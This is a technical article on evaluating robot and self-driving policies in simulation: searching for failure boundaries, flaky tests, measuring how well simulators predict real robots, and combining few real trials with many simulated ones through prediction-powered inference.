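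The engineers' doubts were mainly about what the simulation left out. It had too little sensor noise and no moving obstacles, and real industrial equipment is rarely as regular as a cube or a cylinder. Some wanted further tests on the real robot. One engineer said Surrealist had already shown every failure they had seen, but field tests of the current release revealed two new types of failure, and the team asked for simulated tests to investigate them. The survey is good evidence that engineers found the tool useful, but it provides much less evidence about how many failures the tool misses.

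MazraehKhatiri reports that the company later moved this kind of testing to a simulator that runs many copies in parallel, which cut the time for a set of tests from hours to minutes.

### Mapping where a robot starts to fail

Engineers sometimes want to know when a robot stops being reliable, such as how heavy or slippery an object can be before an arm drops it. Kim's ROBOGATE searches for such limits in two stages, using simulated arms that follow a hand-written program to pick up an object and put it down. For the Franka Panda, an arm with a two-fingered gripper, the cases vary in eight ways, including the object's mass and friction and the number of obstacles.

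The first stage spreads 20,000 runs evenly over the parameter ranges, half on the Franka and half on an arm with a suction gripper. It uses Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into as many slices as there are runs and samples each slice once. The program then divides each parameter's range into ten parts and finds those where the Franka succeeded in 30% to 70% of runs. The second stage puts 10,000 more Franka runs where these parts overlap. All 30,000 runs took less than 14 hours on one graphics card.

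Kim fitted a statistical model to predict which runs would fail. With the first stage's data, it had a 75.4% chance of ranking a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. Adding the second stage raised this to 78.0%. Some of this small gain may come from having twice as much data on the Franka, so a fair comparison would add 10,000 evenly spread runs instead of the second stage. The second stage's benefit is also in doubt because only 31.1% of it covered the boundary, less than the roughly 40% Kim expected from uniform sampling within the same narrowed ranges.

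The fitted boundary needs checking too. For an object of mass m kilograms, it gives the friction at which the Franka succeeds half the time as

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

For a 1-kilogram object, the equation predicts that the arm will succeed at least half the time only at values of 0.82 or above, but the paper's text gives 0.62. An operator who relied on the lower figure would expect the arm to succeed at least half the time in conditions where the equation predicts that it will usually fail.

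ROBOGATE also includes a fixed list of 68 scenarios, and a scripted controller for the Franka succeeded in all of them. The Franka succeeded in only 33.3% of the 10,000 evenly spread runs. Many of those runs combined extreme values that might never occur in a factory, but the difference shows how much a success rate depends on the choice of cases.

Kim tried seven learned policies on the same list of scenarios, and none completed any of them. One of the policies, GR00T N1.6, had succeeded in 97.65% of trials in a different simulator. Kim blames differences between the simulators, but the objects, layouts and camera positions also differed. Every policy failed even the easy scenarios, which suggests that the connection between policy and simulator may also be faulty. The scripted controller's success doesn't rule this out if that controller could work without interpreting camera images.

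### When the intended encounter never happens

In the hand-worked search, the pedestrian who waited 14 seconds and walked at 0.6 metres per second came too close to the robot. Suppose the developers release new software that slows the robot near doorways, so that it arrives after 23 seconds instead of 20. By then, the pedestrian is 2.4 metres past the crossing point. The robot now passes the test only because the encounter never happens.

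*Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Rong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for self-driving cars. Its orchestrator program predicts at every step when the tested car will reach the place where the encounter should happen. If the other vehicle would miss the encounter, the orchestrator changes that vehicle's speed or route, or gives its role to a better-placed one. It also tries to keep the remaining traffic out of the way.

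Rong and colleagues check whether the encounter happened and separately judge how the tested car responded. A run counts as a test of cutting in only if the other vehicle starts in the next lane, moves into the tested car's lane close in front of it, and finishes 0.5 to 10 metres ahead. They then judge the tested car's response on collisions, near-collisions, harsh swerving, leaving the road and failing to recover.

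Four methods were tuned on one simple driving program, then tried on a more assertive version and a more cautious one. The orchestrator produced all three scenes in each of six types of scenario. A method with fixed scripts produced all three only for overtaking, and averaged one or two in the other five types. The experiment was small, but the same approach should work for a robot in a corridor.

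With orchestration, a vehicle that keeps adjusting its speed to cause a collision may leave even a perfect driver no way to avoid one. A collision that no controller could avoid is weak evidence against the controller being tested. Rong and colleagues can make the encounter easier by allowing more time before the predicted collision. One learned driving policy became increasingly successful at a left turn as they raised this time from zero to 2 seconds.

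### The same test with a different result

A flaky test gives different results when nothing has changed. Osikowicz and colleagues replayed a cut-in scenario in CARLA, and the other car sometimes pulled ahead and caused a severe crash. In another replay, the other car stayed further back, and the tested car recovered from a milder collision and finished its route.

Such differences can come from simulator tasks that run in parallel and finish in a varying order, or from tiny rounding errors that grow during a run. The robot's own software can add more. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *DeFT* that the planning component of the driving software Apollo always gives the same output for the same input. But messages from other components arrive at slightly different times, so the planner's input varies from run to run.

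Measured rates vary widely. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) compares five combinations of simulator and driving software, while *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports the rate in a single set of tests.

| Study | What changed between runs | Flaky tests |
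|---|---|---|
| *Machine Learning-based Test Selection* | Pass or fail | 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of failure |
| Amini and colleagues | Pass or fail | 1% to 74%, depending on the combination and requirement |
| Huai and colleagues | Whether there was a collision | 187 of 6,158 (3%) |
| Osikowicz and colleagues, CARLA | Number of violations of any requirement | 96 of 220 (43.6%) |
| Osikowicz and colleagues, the simpler simulator MetaDrive | Number of violations of any requirement | 3 of 1,000 (0.3%) |

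These rates aren't directly comparable. Osikowicz and colleagues ran each test ten times and called it flaky if the number of violations varied between runs, even if every run failed. They also used different driving software in the two simulators. All the rates come from self-driving cars, but *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes the same problem with a small mobile robot, where the variation came from the system running the tests.

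A single pass therefore means little if the test is flaky. In one of Huai and colleagues' scenarios, the car avoided a collision in 16 of 20 runs. If the true failure rate is one in five, the chance of seeing no failure is 80% with one run and about 11% with ten. Amini and colleagues compared running each random test once with running it several times and keeping the worst result. Repeating the tests revealed between 12 and 888 more failures, depending on the set-up.

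Developers sometimes discard flaky tests, which is risky because these may be the cases where the robot is closest to failing. Conditions in real corridors also vary between runs, and a robot that hits someone in one run out of five is dangerous. However, some failures are artefacts of the simulation. In one of Amini and colleagues' reruns, a car left the road for no apparent reason, crossed a car park and crashed into a building.

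*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in two simulators and looking for failures that occur in both. That should filter out many simulator artefacts, but it could also discard a genuine failure that only the more accurate simulator reproduces. Huai and colleagues instead record the messages that led to a bad decision and replay them to the planning component alone. This reproduces the decision reliably, so a programmer can fix it. Measuring how often the complete car fails still requires repeated runs.

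### Simulated people

In Amini and colleagues' driving tests, pedestrians were stationary objects on the pavement. In interviews that Ortega and colleagues analysed, one specialist said that people were difficult to model in the standard simulator. Passing tests with stationary pedestrians shows very little about how a robot would behave around people.

Giving a search more control over simulated people can make them less realistic. If the search can change a pedestrian's speed at every step, the lowest-scoring scenario may be one where the pedestrian stops, waits for the robot and then jumps in front of it. Engineers can limit speeds and accelerations to those in recordings of real people, or use adaptive stress testing to penalise unlikely movements. Either way, someone should watch the replay to check that the behaviour is plausible before a programmer spends time on the failure.

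Even ordinary movements can be implausible in context. The pedestrian in the hand-worked search walks steadily into the robot's path without looking up. Most people would stop once they saw the robot, and simulating that would produce fewer failures. But a patient concentrating on a drip stand might not notice it, so dismissing the failure as unrealistic would be a mistake. The developers could simulate both kinds of pedestrian and report the results separately, because combining them into one failure rate requires knowing what proportion of people in the corridor will look up.

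## Measuring how well a simulator predicts the real robot

A company that has simulated thousands of deliveries still has to find out how far the results apply to the real robot. Suppose it has three versions of a delivery policy and somehow knows how often each one succeeds in a real hospital:

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 60% |
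| C | 60% | 40% |

This simulator ranks the three policies in the right order, so it is a good guide to which is best, but it predicts their success rates poorly, putting each one 20 points too low. The table also doesn't show whether the simulated robot fails in the same situations as the real one. A simulator could give policy A its true failure rate of 10% but have it fail at wet floors when the real robot fails at glass doors, and the company could then spend a month repairing the wrong fault.

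Each of these properties needs its own measure. Researchers check rankings by measuring correlation and rank violations, success rates by taking the difference between the simulated and real rates, and individual failures by running the same case in the simulator and on the robot.

### Correlation and rank violations

The usual measure of ranking is the Pearson correlation coefficient. If policy i has real score Rᵢ and simulated score Sᵢ, and the averages over all policies are R̄ and S̄, then

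r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √(Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²)

The result, r, is 1 if the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line and about 0 if they have no linear relation. For the three policies above, r is exactly 1 despite the 20-point error. It would also be 1 if the simulated rates were 13%, 12% and 10%, so r can be high even when every policy nearly always fails in the simulator.

Mean maximum rank violation measures how much harm a wrong ranking could do. For each policy, we find the others that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest real difference among them:

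MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, counting only pairs in the wrong order

A correct ranking has a violation of 0. If the simulator swapped A and B, which differ by 0.1 in reality, the violation would be (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.07. Swapping B and C would double it to about 0.13, because mistakenly choosing C over B would lose twice as many deliveries as choosing B over A.

Neither measure is very useful with only a few policies. If the real and simulated scores were unrelated and normally distributed, r would still reach 0.9 about 5% of the time with four policies and about 14% of the time with three.

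### Simulated copies of real rooms

Most recent work on ranking concerns generalist policies, which take camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and attempt many different tasks. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built simulated copies of real scenes to test these policies. Someone films the scene for a few minutes, and a program uses a technique called Gaussian splatting to turn the video into a cloud of small coloured discs that looks realistic from any angle. The program also extracts solid surfaces so that a physics engine can calculate collisions. A new scene usually takes less than 20 minutes of human work.

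In one paper, researchers copied six tabletop scenes in simulation, with tasks such as putting food in a bowl or scissors in a container. In each scene, they ran every policy 20 times on the real robot and 50 times in simulation, and scored each run by how far the robot got through the task. The paper names four policies and lists a variant of one of them in its training settings. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9 over the six scenes and was 0.81 in the worst. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on Libero, a popular hand-built benchmark, although some did badly on the real robot.

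To get these results, Jain and colleagues first gave each policy brief extra training on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies. A developer who deploys the original policy will therefore have tested a slightly different one in simulation.

Jain and colleagues attribute the gap between simulated and real performance to the images, based on an experiment with one policy. When the policy saw real images but the arm followed simulated motions, its performance did not drop. When it saw simulated images but the arm moved as the real one did, performance fell by about 25%. However, the arm handled real objects in the first arrangement and simulated objects in the second, so some of the loss may have come from simulated contact. Unfamiliar images may also help explain why the seven learned policies in the previous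 section failed every ROBOGATE scenario.

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) did not need the extra training. It also builds scenes from video, and over seven tasks it had an average correlation of 0.911 and a rank violation of only 0.018. When the same unaltered policies were run in Jain and colleagues' simulator, the average correlation was more than 0.59 lower. This is a big improvement, but the evidence is limited because only five policies attempted the four easier tasks and only three attempted the harder ones.

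Scoring each step of a task separately raised the average correlation from 0.90 to 0.95. In a long task, most policies may fail at the same difficult step, so a plain success rate would hide the differences between them.

### Simulators that generate video

A physics engine stores the position, speed and mass of every object. It calculates the forces, moves the objects and then draws an image. A learned video simulator is a neural network trained on recordings of robots. It generates the next few frames from the recent ones and the robot's next movement, without storing any object's position, speed or mass. The policy reacts to the new frames, and the cycle repeats. A run can start from a photograph of the scene, so nobody has to build a 3D model.

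The drawback is that the network isn't guaranteed to follow ordinary physics, so a cup may vanish when the gripper touches it. Errors also accumulate, because the network builds each new frame on ones it generated earlier. The simulator has no coordinates, so a monitor can't look up the distance to the nearest person. A human or a second AI model has to judge the video instead.

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) reduced the accumulation of errors by training the network partly on its own imperfect frames. They then tested eight policies from RoboArena, a large public comparison on real robot arms. Each simulated run started from the first images of a real one and lasted 30 seconds. GPT-4o scored the resulting 4,186 videos from 0 to 5, and the policies' average scores correlated with the real leaderboard at 0.989. The whole exercise took about 100 hours on one H100 graphics processor.

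That figure depends partly on the scoring. The scale gives a policy partial credit if the video goes wrong after the robot has reached the right object, so that the simulator's mistake lowers the policy's score less. With a plain success rate, the correlation was 0.901. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the videos instead, the correlation was 0.944 with the scale and 0.876 without. Jeon and colleagues compared these scoring options on the same eight policies, so the best option might do slightly worse on new policies.

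An earlier video simulator, Ctrl-World, did much worse. Jain and colleagues had people score its videos and found a rank violation of 0.22. The videos often showed made-up events when the robot touched something.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images so that the robot appeared to be in places such as an operating room, a mine tunnel or a spacecraft. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.970 with the same leaderboard as before, and the researchers suggest using the method before sending robots to such places. But no robot had worked in a real mine or operating room, and a simulator that ignored the scenery would have done just as well on this test. The result shows that the edited backgrounds hardly changed the ranking, but it provides no evidence about how well any policy would work in an operating room.

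### One policy on several tasks

Researchers can also calculate a correlation across tasks instead of policies. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulator whose robot arms follow the real arms to within millimetres. The company trained one policy entirely on real data and tested it on eight tasks, both in simulation and on the robot.

| Correlation between simulated and real results | Five general tasks | All eight tasks |
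|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Progress through the task | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The report's headline figure, 0.84, indicates how well the simulator predicts which tasks are hard for this policy. Because the figure comes from only one policy, we can't use it to judge whether the simulator would correctly predict which of two policies is better.

The three tasks that lowered the correlation need precise movements. In one, the robot puts a pair of glasses on a shelf. It succeeded in 70% of real runs but in none of the simulated runs. In simulation, the legs of the glasses tended to fold after a failed attempt, and the policy had never learned to handle folded glasses.

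Similar success rates can hide differences in behaviour. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real runs and 80% of simulated ones. The real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, but the simulated robot needed repeated attempts in nearly every run, ten in one example. A requirement with a deadline, or a monitor that counted failed grasps, would have exposed the difference.

The four studies' correlations are not directly comparable:

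| Study | What it compared | Number of policies | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Policies, separately in six scenes | 4, plus possibly a variant | 0.9 on average |
| Ranawaka and colleagues | Policies, on seven tasks | 5 on four tasks, 3 on the others | 0.911 on average |
| Jeon and colleagues | Policies, averaged over many tasks and places | 8 | 0.989, or 0.901 by success rate |
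| X Square Robot | Tasks | 1 | 0.84, or 0.74 by success rate |

A hospital choosing between robots would learn most from comparing policies in rooms like its own, which is closest to what Jain and colleagues did. Averaging over many places tends to raise the correlation because local errors cancel out, but those errors still affect how well the simulator predicts a robot's behaviour in the hospital's own rooms.

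### A good ranking with the wrong success rate

In *GSWorld*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) give a real example of a simulator that ranks policies well but underestimates their success. They trained two types of policy, ACT and π0, on real data and tested them on a robot arm and in a simulator that uses Gaussian splatting. Each policy attempted each task 25 times in simulation and 10 times on the real arm, with half credit for partly completing the task.

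| Task | ACT, real | ACT, simulated | π0, real | π0, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle on a box | 50% | 44% | 60% | 52% |
| Pour sauce on bread | 40% | 28% | 60% | 40% |
| Stack two cans | 50% | 42% | 40% | 32% |
| Arrange two cans at a rack | 60% | 48% | 60% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 40.5% | 55% | 43.5% |

(The paper gives the 40.5% as 41%.) The correlation over the eight pairs of scores is 0.87. Wherever the two policies' real scores differ, the better one also scores higher in simulation. But all eight simulated scores are below the real ones, by between 6 and 20 points. With ten real runs, any single difference could easily be due to chance, but if the simulator had no bias, all eight would fall on the same side less than 1% of the time.

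Adding the average error of 10.5 points to every simulated score would work only for policies with a similar bias, and Jiang and colleagues' other results suggest that the bias can change direction. They also trained policies purely on simulated data, for the same arm and the same four tasks. After five rounds of training, these policies averaged 75% in the simulator and 63.75% on the real robot, so adding 10.5 points would have increased the error from 11.25 to 21.75 points.

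The change of direction could also make the simulator rank policies incorrectly. After three rounds, the policies trained in simulation averaged 54.5% in the simulator, 11 points ahead of the π0 policies trained on real data. On the real robot, they averaged 47.5% and were 7.5 points behind. With about 40 real runs on each side, the difference on the robot might be due to chance. Still, we would expect this reversal if training in a simulator rewards behaviour that works only there, as the first section described. A developer should be very wary of using a simulator to compare a policy that was trained in it with one that wasn't.

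The next section explains how a few real runs can correct a biased simulated rate statistically.

### Running the same case twice

Neither correlation nor the difference in rates reveals whether the simulator and the robot fail in the same cases. That takes paired trials. If we count a simulated failure as a prediction that the real robot will fail, there are two useful measures:

precision = failures in both / all simulated failures
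recall = failures in both / all real failures

Low precision means engineers waste time on faults that exist only in the simulator, and low recall means the simulated tests miss faults in the real robot.

Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, measured both with a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that uses a camera and a neural network to steer round a taped track. They tried to make it leave the track by adding up to ten small circular patches of noise to the camera image. A search program looked for patches that changed the steering as much as possible while altering few pixels. It used 51 representative images so that a set of patches would work in more than one part of the track.

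The search produced 600 sets of patches. From these, they selected 30 that had driven the simulated rover off the track and 30 that had not. They simulated each set twice and ran it once on the real rover, then compared each simulated run with the real one:

| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 |

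Precision is 58/61, or 0.95, and recall is 58/86, or 0.67. A simulated failure was therefore strong evidence that the real rover would fail too. A simulated pass was poor evidence of safety, because the real rover failed in 28 of those 59 cases (47%).

### How far to trust the LeoRover figures

Every case in the LeoRover study used patches designed to upset the steering. The real rover left the track in 43 of its 60 runs, so a simulator that predicted failure at random would have had a precision of 0.72. The 47% is also far higher than anyone should expect for driving without patches.

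Recall depends on the mix of cases as well. Half of the selected sets had caused a simulated failure, but in the search program's typical output the proportion was about 70%. If the two kinds of error stayed equally common, recall over all 600 sets would be roughly

(0.7 × 58/61) / (0.7 × 58/61 + 0.3 × 28/59) = 0.82

The simulator would be no better than before, so a recall figure means little unless the developer also reports how the cases were chosen.

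Each real run appears twice in the 120 comparisons, so they are not independent. This also affects the study's result on when the rovers left the track. In cases where both did, the real rover tended to leave earlier when the simulated one left earlier, with a correlation of 0.617. The paper gives the probability of such a correlation arising by chance as 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. That matches a calculation with 58 separate cases, but there were only 27. With 27, the probability is about 0.0006, which is still small enough to take the result seriously.

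Sohail and colleagues also used a large oval track with long straights in simulation, but a U-shaped real track with tighter turns that left the rover less room to recover. They wanted to see whether the patches would work on another track, so some of the 28 misses may be due to the harder track rather than simulator errors. They also defined failure differently. In simulation, the rover failed when it was too far from the centre line. On the real track, it failed only when both front wheels crossed the tape and the camera lost sight of the line.

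With only one real run per case, engineers also cannot separate the simulator's errors from the robot's own variability. Suppose a robot fails a certain case 20% of the time because of uncontrolled factors, such as small differences in its starting position. Two real runs of that case will disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, and a perfect simulator would disagree with the real robot equally often. Engineers can estimate how much agreement to expect from a perfect simulator by repeating some of the real runs.

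The simulated runs also varied. Two of the four counts in the table are odd, which can happen only if at least one set of patches gave different results in its two simulated runs.

### A real car on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, found nearly the opposite pattern with a full-size self-driving car at a test site in California. They scanned part of the site with lasers and cameras to build a detailed simulated copy. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the hesitation lasted. After finding safe and unsafe cases in simulation, they reproduced some of these on the track with a dummy as the pedestrian.

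| | Simulated failures that also failed in reality | Simulated passes that also passed in reality |
|---|---|---|
| LeoRover | 95% | 53% |
| Car on the test track | 62.5% | 93.3% |

A pass in simulation was fairly good evidence that the car would pass on the track, but more than a third of the simulated failures did not recur there. The car hit the dummy in at least one of the failures that did recur.

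The car's simulator isn't necessarily better at detecting danger. Fremont and colleagues chose cases to represent different groups of results, so some of their safe cases may have been safe by a wide margin, whereas all the LeoRover's passes involved an attempt to throw it off course. The car's percentages may also come from very few runs, since the smallest counts that produce them are 5 of 8 and 14 of 15.

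The two studies give good reason not to quote one figure for how well simulation predicts reality, because the figures vary with the robot, the simulator and especially the choice of cases. A developer who wants to know how reliable a simulated pass is near the limits of the robot's ability should choose cases near those limits, where simulation and reality will probably agree less often.

Fremont and colleagues also compared the simulated and real paths of the car and the pedestrian. The paths had similar shapes but differed measurably, for example in how close the car came to the pedestrian. Repeated simulations of the same case also differed, but by less. If the gap between simulation and reality were no larger than the variation between repeated runs, it would be hard to attribute to the simulator.

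### Robots that slid along walls

A simulator can predict well for one set of policies and badly for another. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested nine navigation policies in a laboratory and in a simulated copy of it. When a simulated robot hit a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. The policies had learned to exploit this by scraping past obstacles and taking shortcuts that a real robot couldn't take. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18.

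The researchers then turned off the sliding and adjusted other settings, and the correlation rose to 0.84 without more realistic images. One wrong collision rule had been enough to make the simulator nearly useless for choosing a policy.

If the developers had checked the simulator with a hand-written controller that kept well away from walls, they might have found excellent agreement and then trusted the simulator for learned policies that spent much of their time against walls. Paired trials therefore need to include the policies that the simulator will be used to judge, or at least policies trained in the same way. Engineers can also look for contact that the robot shouldn't need. Counting collisions would have revealed the sliding before anyone used a real robot.

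### Approving a simulator for one use

A simulator's validity depends on what it is used for, so a developer should start by writing down the decision it will support. For a hospital robot, this could be whether a new version of the navigation software is ready for supervised trials in dry corridors. The statement should name the robot, the type of policy and the operating domain.

The right measure depends on the decision the simulator informs. A company picking the best of ten policies can tolerate simulated success rates that are 20 points too low, provided that the error is similar for all ten, but a company that wants to promise a hospital a 98% success rate can't tolerate that error. If the simulator is used to decide which software may go into a corridor with people in it, the most important figure is the share of simulated passes that fail on the real robot.

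Before seeing any results, the developer should set an acceptable limit for the share of simulated passes that the real robot fails. Suppose the limit is 5%. If the engineers choose 59 simulated passes at random from the stated domain and the real robot passes every one, they can be about 95% confident that the true share is below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

The real robot must rely on its own sensors in these runs, for the reason shown by the earlier racing car example. Engineers also need separate runs for tuning the simulator and for testing it. If they tune friction and lighting until 40 simulated runs match 40 real ones, the match shows only that the tuning worked. They need new runs to find out whether the simulator can predict what the real robot will do.

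United Nations guidelines on validating automated driving systems similarly ask developers to assess a simulator's credibility under five headings: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the assessment in question. Training matters because an engineer who picks the wrong friction setting can get wrong results from an accurate simulator. A hospital could reasonably ask a robot supplier for the same five-part assessment.

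Approval should lapse when something important changes. A new camera or a different floor is a reason to repeat some of the paired trials. So is retraining the policy, even if the simulator's code hasn't changed, because the new policy may rely on a part of the simulator that nobody has checked.

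## Estimating real success rates from few real and many simulated trials

Suppose a delivery robot succeeds in nine of ten trials on a hospital ward. Its true success rate could still be well below 90%, because the result of so few trials depends heavily on chance. A robot that succeeds only 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of succeeding in at least nine of ten trials.

A confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. The usual choice for success rates is the Clopper-Pearson interval, according to *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024). At the 95% level, its lower limit is the rate at which nine or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is the rate at which nine or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

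10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.555
1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.997

The true rate could therefore be anything from about 56% to over 99%. If engineers computed such intervals for many robots, at least 95% of them would contain that robot's true rate. Other formulas give slightly different limits. The Wilson interval here runs from 60% to 98%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tabulates Wilson intervals for every possible result of ten trials.

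More trials narrow the margin of error, but slowly. For a success rate near 90%, *RoboLab* (2026) gives a margin of about 19 points either way with ten trials and 6 points with 100. Few researchers run that many. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on learned control of robot hands, 89 of which include experiments on real robots. Nineteen of those 89 do not report the number of trials. Among the papers that give a number for each task or condition, the most common is ten.

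Even ten real trials can show that a simulator overestimates a policy's success rate. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), one policy succeeded in 99% of simulated runs and in eight of ten real ones. If its real success rate were 99%, ten runs would include two or more failures only 0.4% of the time. The real rate is almost certainly lower, but it could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

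### Correcting the simulated average

Prediction-powered inference combines a few hard-to-collect measurements with many easily generated predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it for scientific data supplemented by machine-learning predictions in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Badithela, Snyder and colleagues applied it to robots as SureSim in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). SureSim treats each simulated run as a prediction of the matching real run.

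The engineers run n paired trials and N further simulations. Let Y be 1 if the real robot succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let F be the same for the simulated robot. The estimate of the real success rate is

(1/N) Σ Fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Fᵢ)

The first term is the average over the further simulations. The second is the average difference between real and simulated results in the paired trials, and it corrects the simulator's bias. (SureSim's standard version includes the paired simulations in the first average too, which makes little difference when N is much larger than n.)

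Say the hospital robot completes 60 paired trials, with 48 real successes and 42 simulated ones. In 1,000 further simulations, it succeeds 72% of the time. The estimate is

0.72 + (48 − 42)/60 = 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82

The real trials alone give 0.80. The estimate is slightly higher because the simulated robot succeeded more often in the further cases (72%) than in the 60 paired ones (70%), which suggests that the paired cases happened to be a little harder than usual.

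This reasoning works only if the paired cases and the further simulations are random draws from the environments where the robot will work. The simulator's average error is then the same in both groups, apart from chance, and the correction removes it however bad the simulator is. Suppose a fifth of deliveries pass glass doors, where the real robot succeeds 40% of the time, and it succeeds 90% of the time elsewhere, so its true rate is 80%. If the simulator gives 90% everywhere and the engineers run all their paired trials away from the glass, the correction is about zero and the estimate is about 90%. Running more simulations would narrow the interval around that estimate without bringing it closer to 80%.

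Engineers may still run extra trials at glass doors if they weight the results to correct for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions of the method that allow this, provided every kind of case has some chance of being selected. It also warns that using the same data to build the predictor and to correct it makes the interval too narrow. Engineers therefore can't calculate the correction from pairs of real and simulated trials that they have used to tune the simulator.

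### When simulation makes the estimate worse

The success rates alone don't reveal how precise the estimate is. That depends on how often the two robots disagree about the same case. Both columns below have 48 real successes and 42 simulated ones:

| Result of the pair | 8 disagreements | 14 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeeded | 41 | 38 |
| Only the real robot succeeded | 7 | 10 |
| Only the simulated robot succeeded | 1 | 4 |
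| Both failed | 11 | 8 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 0.048 | 0.063 |

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. Here it is

√(V_D/n + V_F/N)

where V_D is the variance of the differences Y − F and V_F is the variance of the simulated results. With eight disagreements, V_D is 8/60 − 0.1² = 0.123. With 14, it is 0.223. V_F is 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20, in both cases.

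The 60 real trials alone give a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/60) = 0.052, so adding the simulations improves the estimate slightly in the first column and worsens it in the second. Simulation helps only if the differences vary less than the real outcomes do (here, if V_D is below 0.16) and there are enough simulations. With ten disagreements, eight in one direction and two in the other, V_D is 0.157, but 1,000 simulations are too few to make the combined estimate better than the real trials alone.

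Running more simulations soon stops helping much. In the first column, an unlimited number would reduce the standard error only from 0.048 to 0.045, because the engineers would still have only 60 pairs from which to estimate the simulator's bias. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) likewise says that existing methods in general don't turn abundant simulation into proportional gains.

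A simulator that predicts average success rates well can still fail this test. *SceneRig* (2026) reports 100 real runs of two policies on five tasks, each run paired with a simulated copy. Real and simulated success rates across the ten combinations of policy and task had a correlation of 0.92, but individual results matched in only 69% of runs. With 31 disagreements in 100, V_D is 0.31 minus the square of the average difference between real and simulated results. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is at most 0.25, so unless at least 28 of the 31 disagreements were in the same direction, adding this simulator at full weight would make an estimate of the overall success rate worse.

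### Giving the simulator less weight

The rule is less discouraging than it looks, because nobody has to use the simulator at full strength. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a weight λ, which for a success rate gives

real average + λ × (average of further simulations − average of paired simulations)

With λ = 1, this is the original estimate, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulator. The best λ is larger when the real and simulated results are more strongly correlated. In the column with 14 disagreements, the best λ is about 0.33, which gives an estimate of 0.80 + 0.33 × 0.02 = 0.81 and a standard error of 0.048. The simulator made the estimate less precise at λ = 1, but now makes it slightly more precise. With eight disagreements, the best λ is about 0.55 and the standard error falls to 0.039.

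These figures treat the best weight as known, but engineers have to estimate it from the same few pairs. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed results and unlimited simulations, the weighted estimate then beats real trials alone only if the correlation between paired results is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. This threshold is 0.13 with 60 pairs but 0.35 with ten, so the method is least dependable when real trials are scarcest. They also found that choosing the weight and computing the interval from the same pairs tends to make the interval too narrow. A standard remedy is to split the pairs in half, use each half to choose the weight for the other, and average the two estimates.

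### SureSim on a robot arm

Badithela and colleagues tested two learned policies on a Franka Panda arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Software produced a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. One policy had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested how well it handled other objects. The other was the generalist policy π0, with extra training on seven objects. Runs could earn partial credit, such as half a point for a successful grasp.

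A single simulated run is a noisy prediction, because a shift of a few millimetres can decide whether a grasp works. The researchers therefore ran 20 simulations from slightly different positions around each real starting point and averaged the scores. This makes the differences vary less without extra real trials.

They repeatedly drew 60 pairs at random from their data, then worked out how many real trials would have given an equally narrow interval without simulation:

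| Test | Correlation of paired scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

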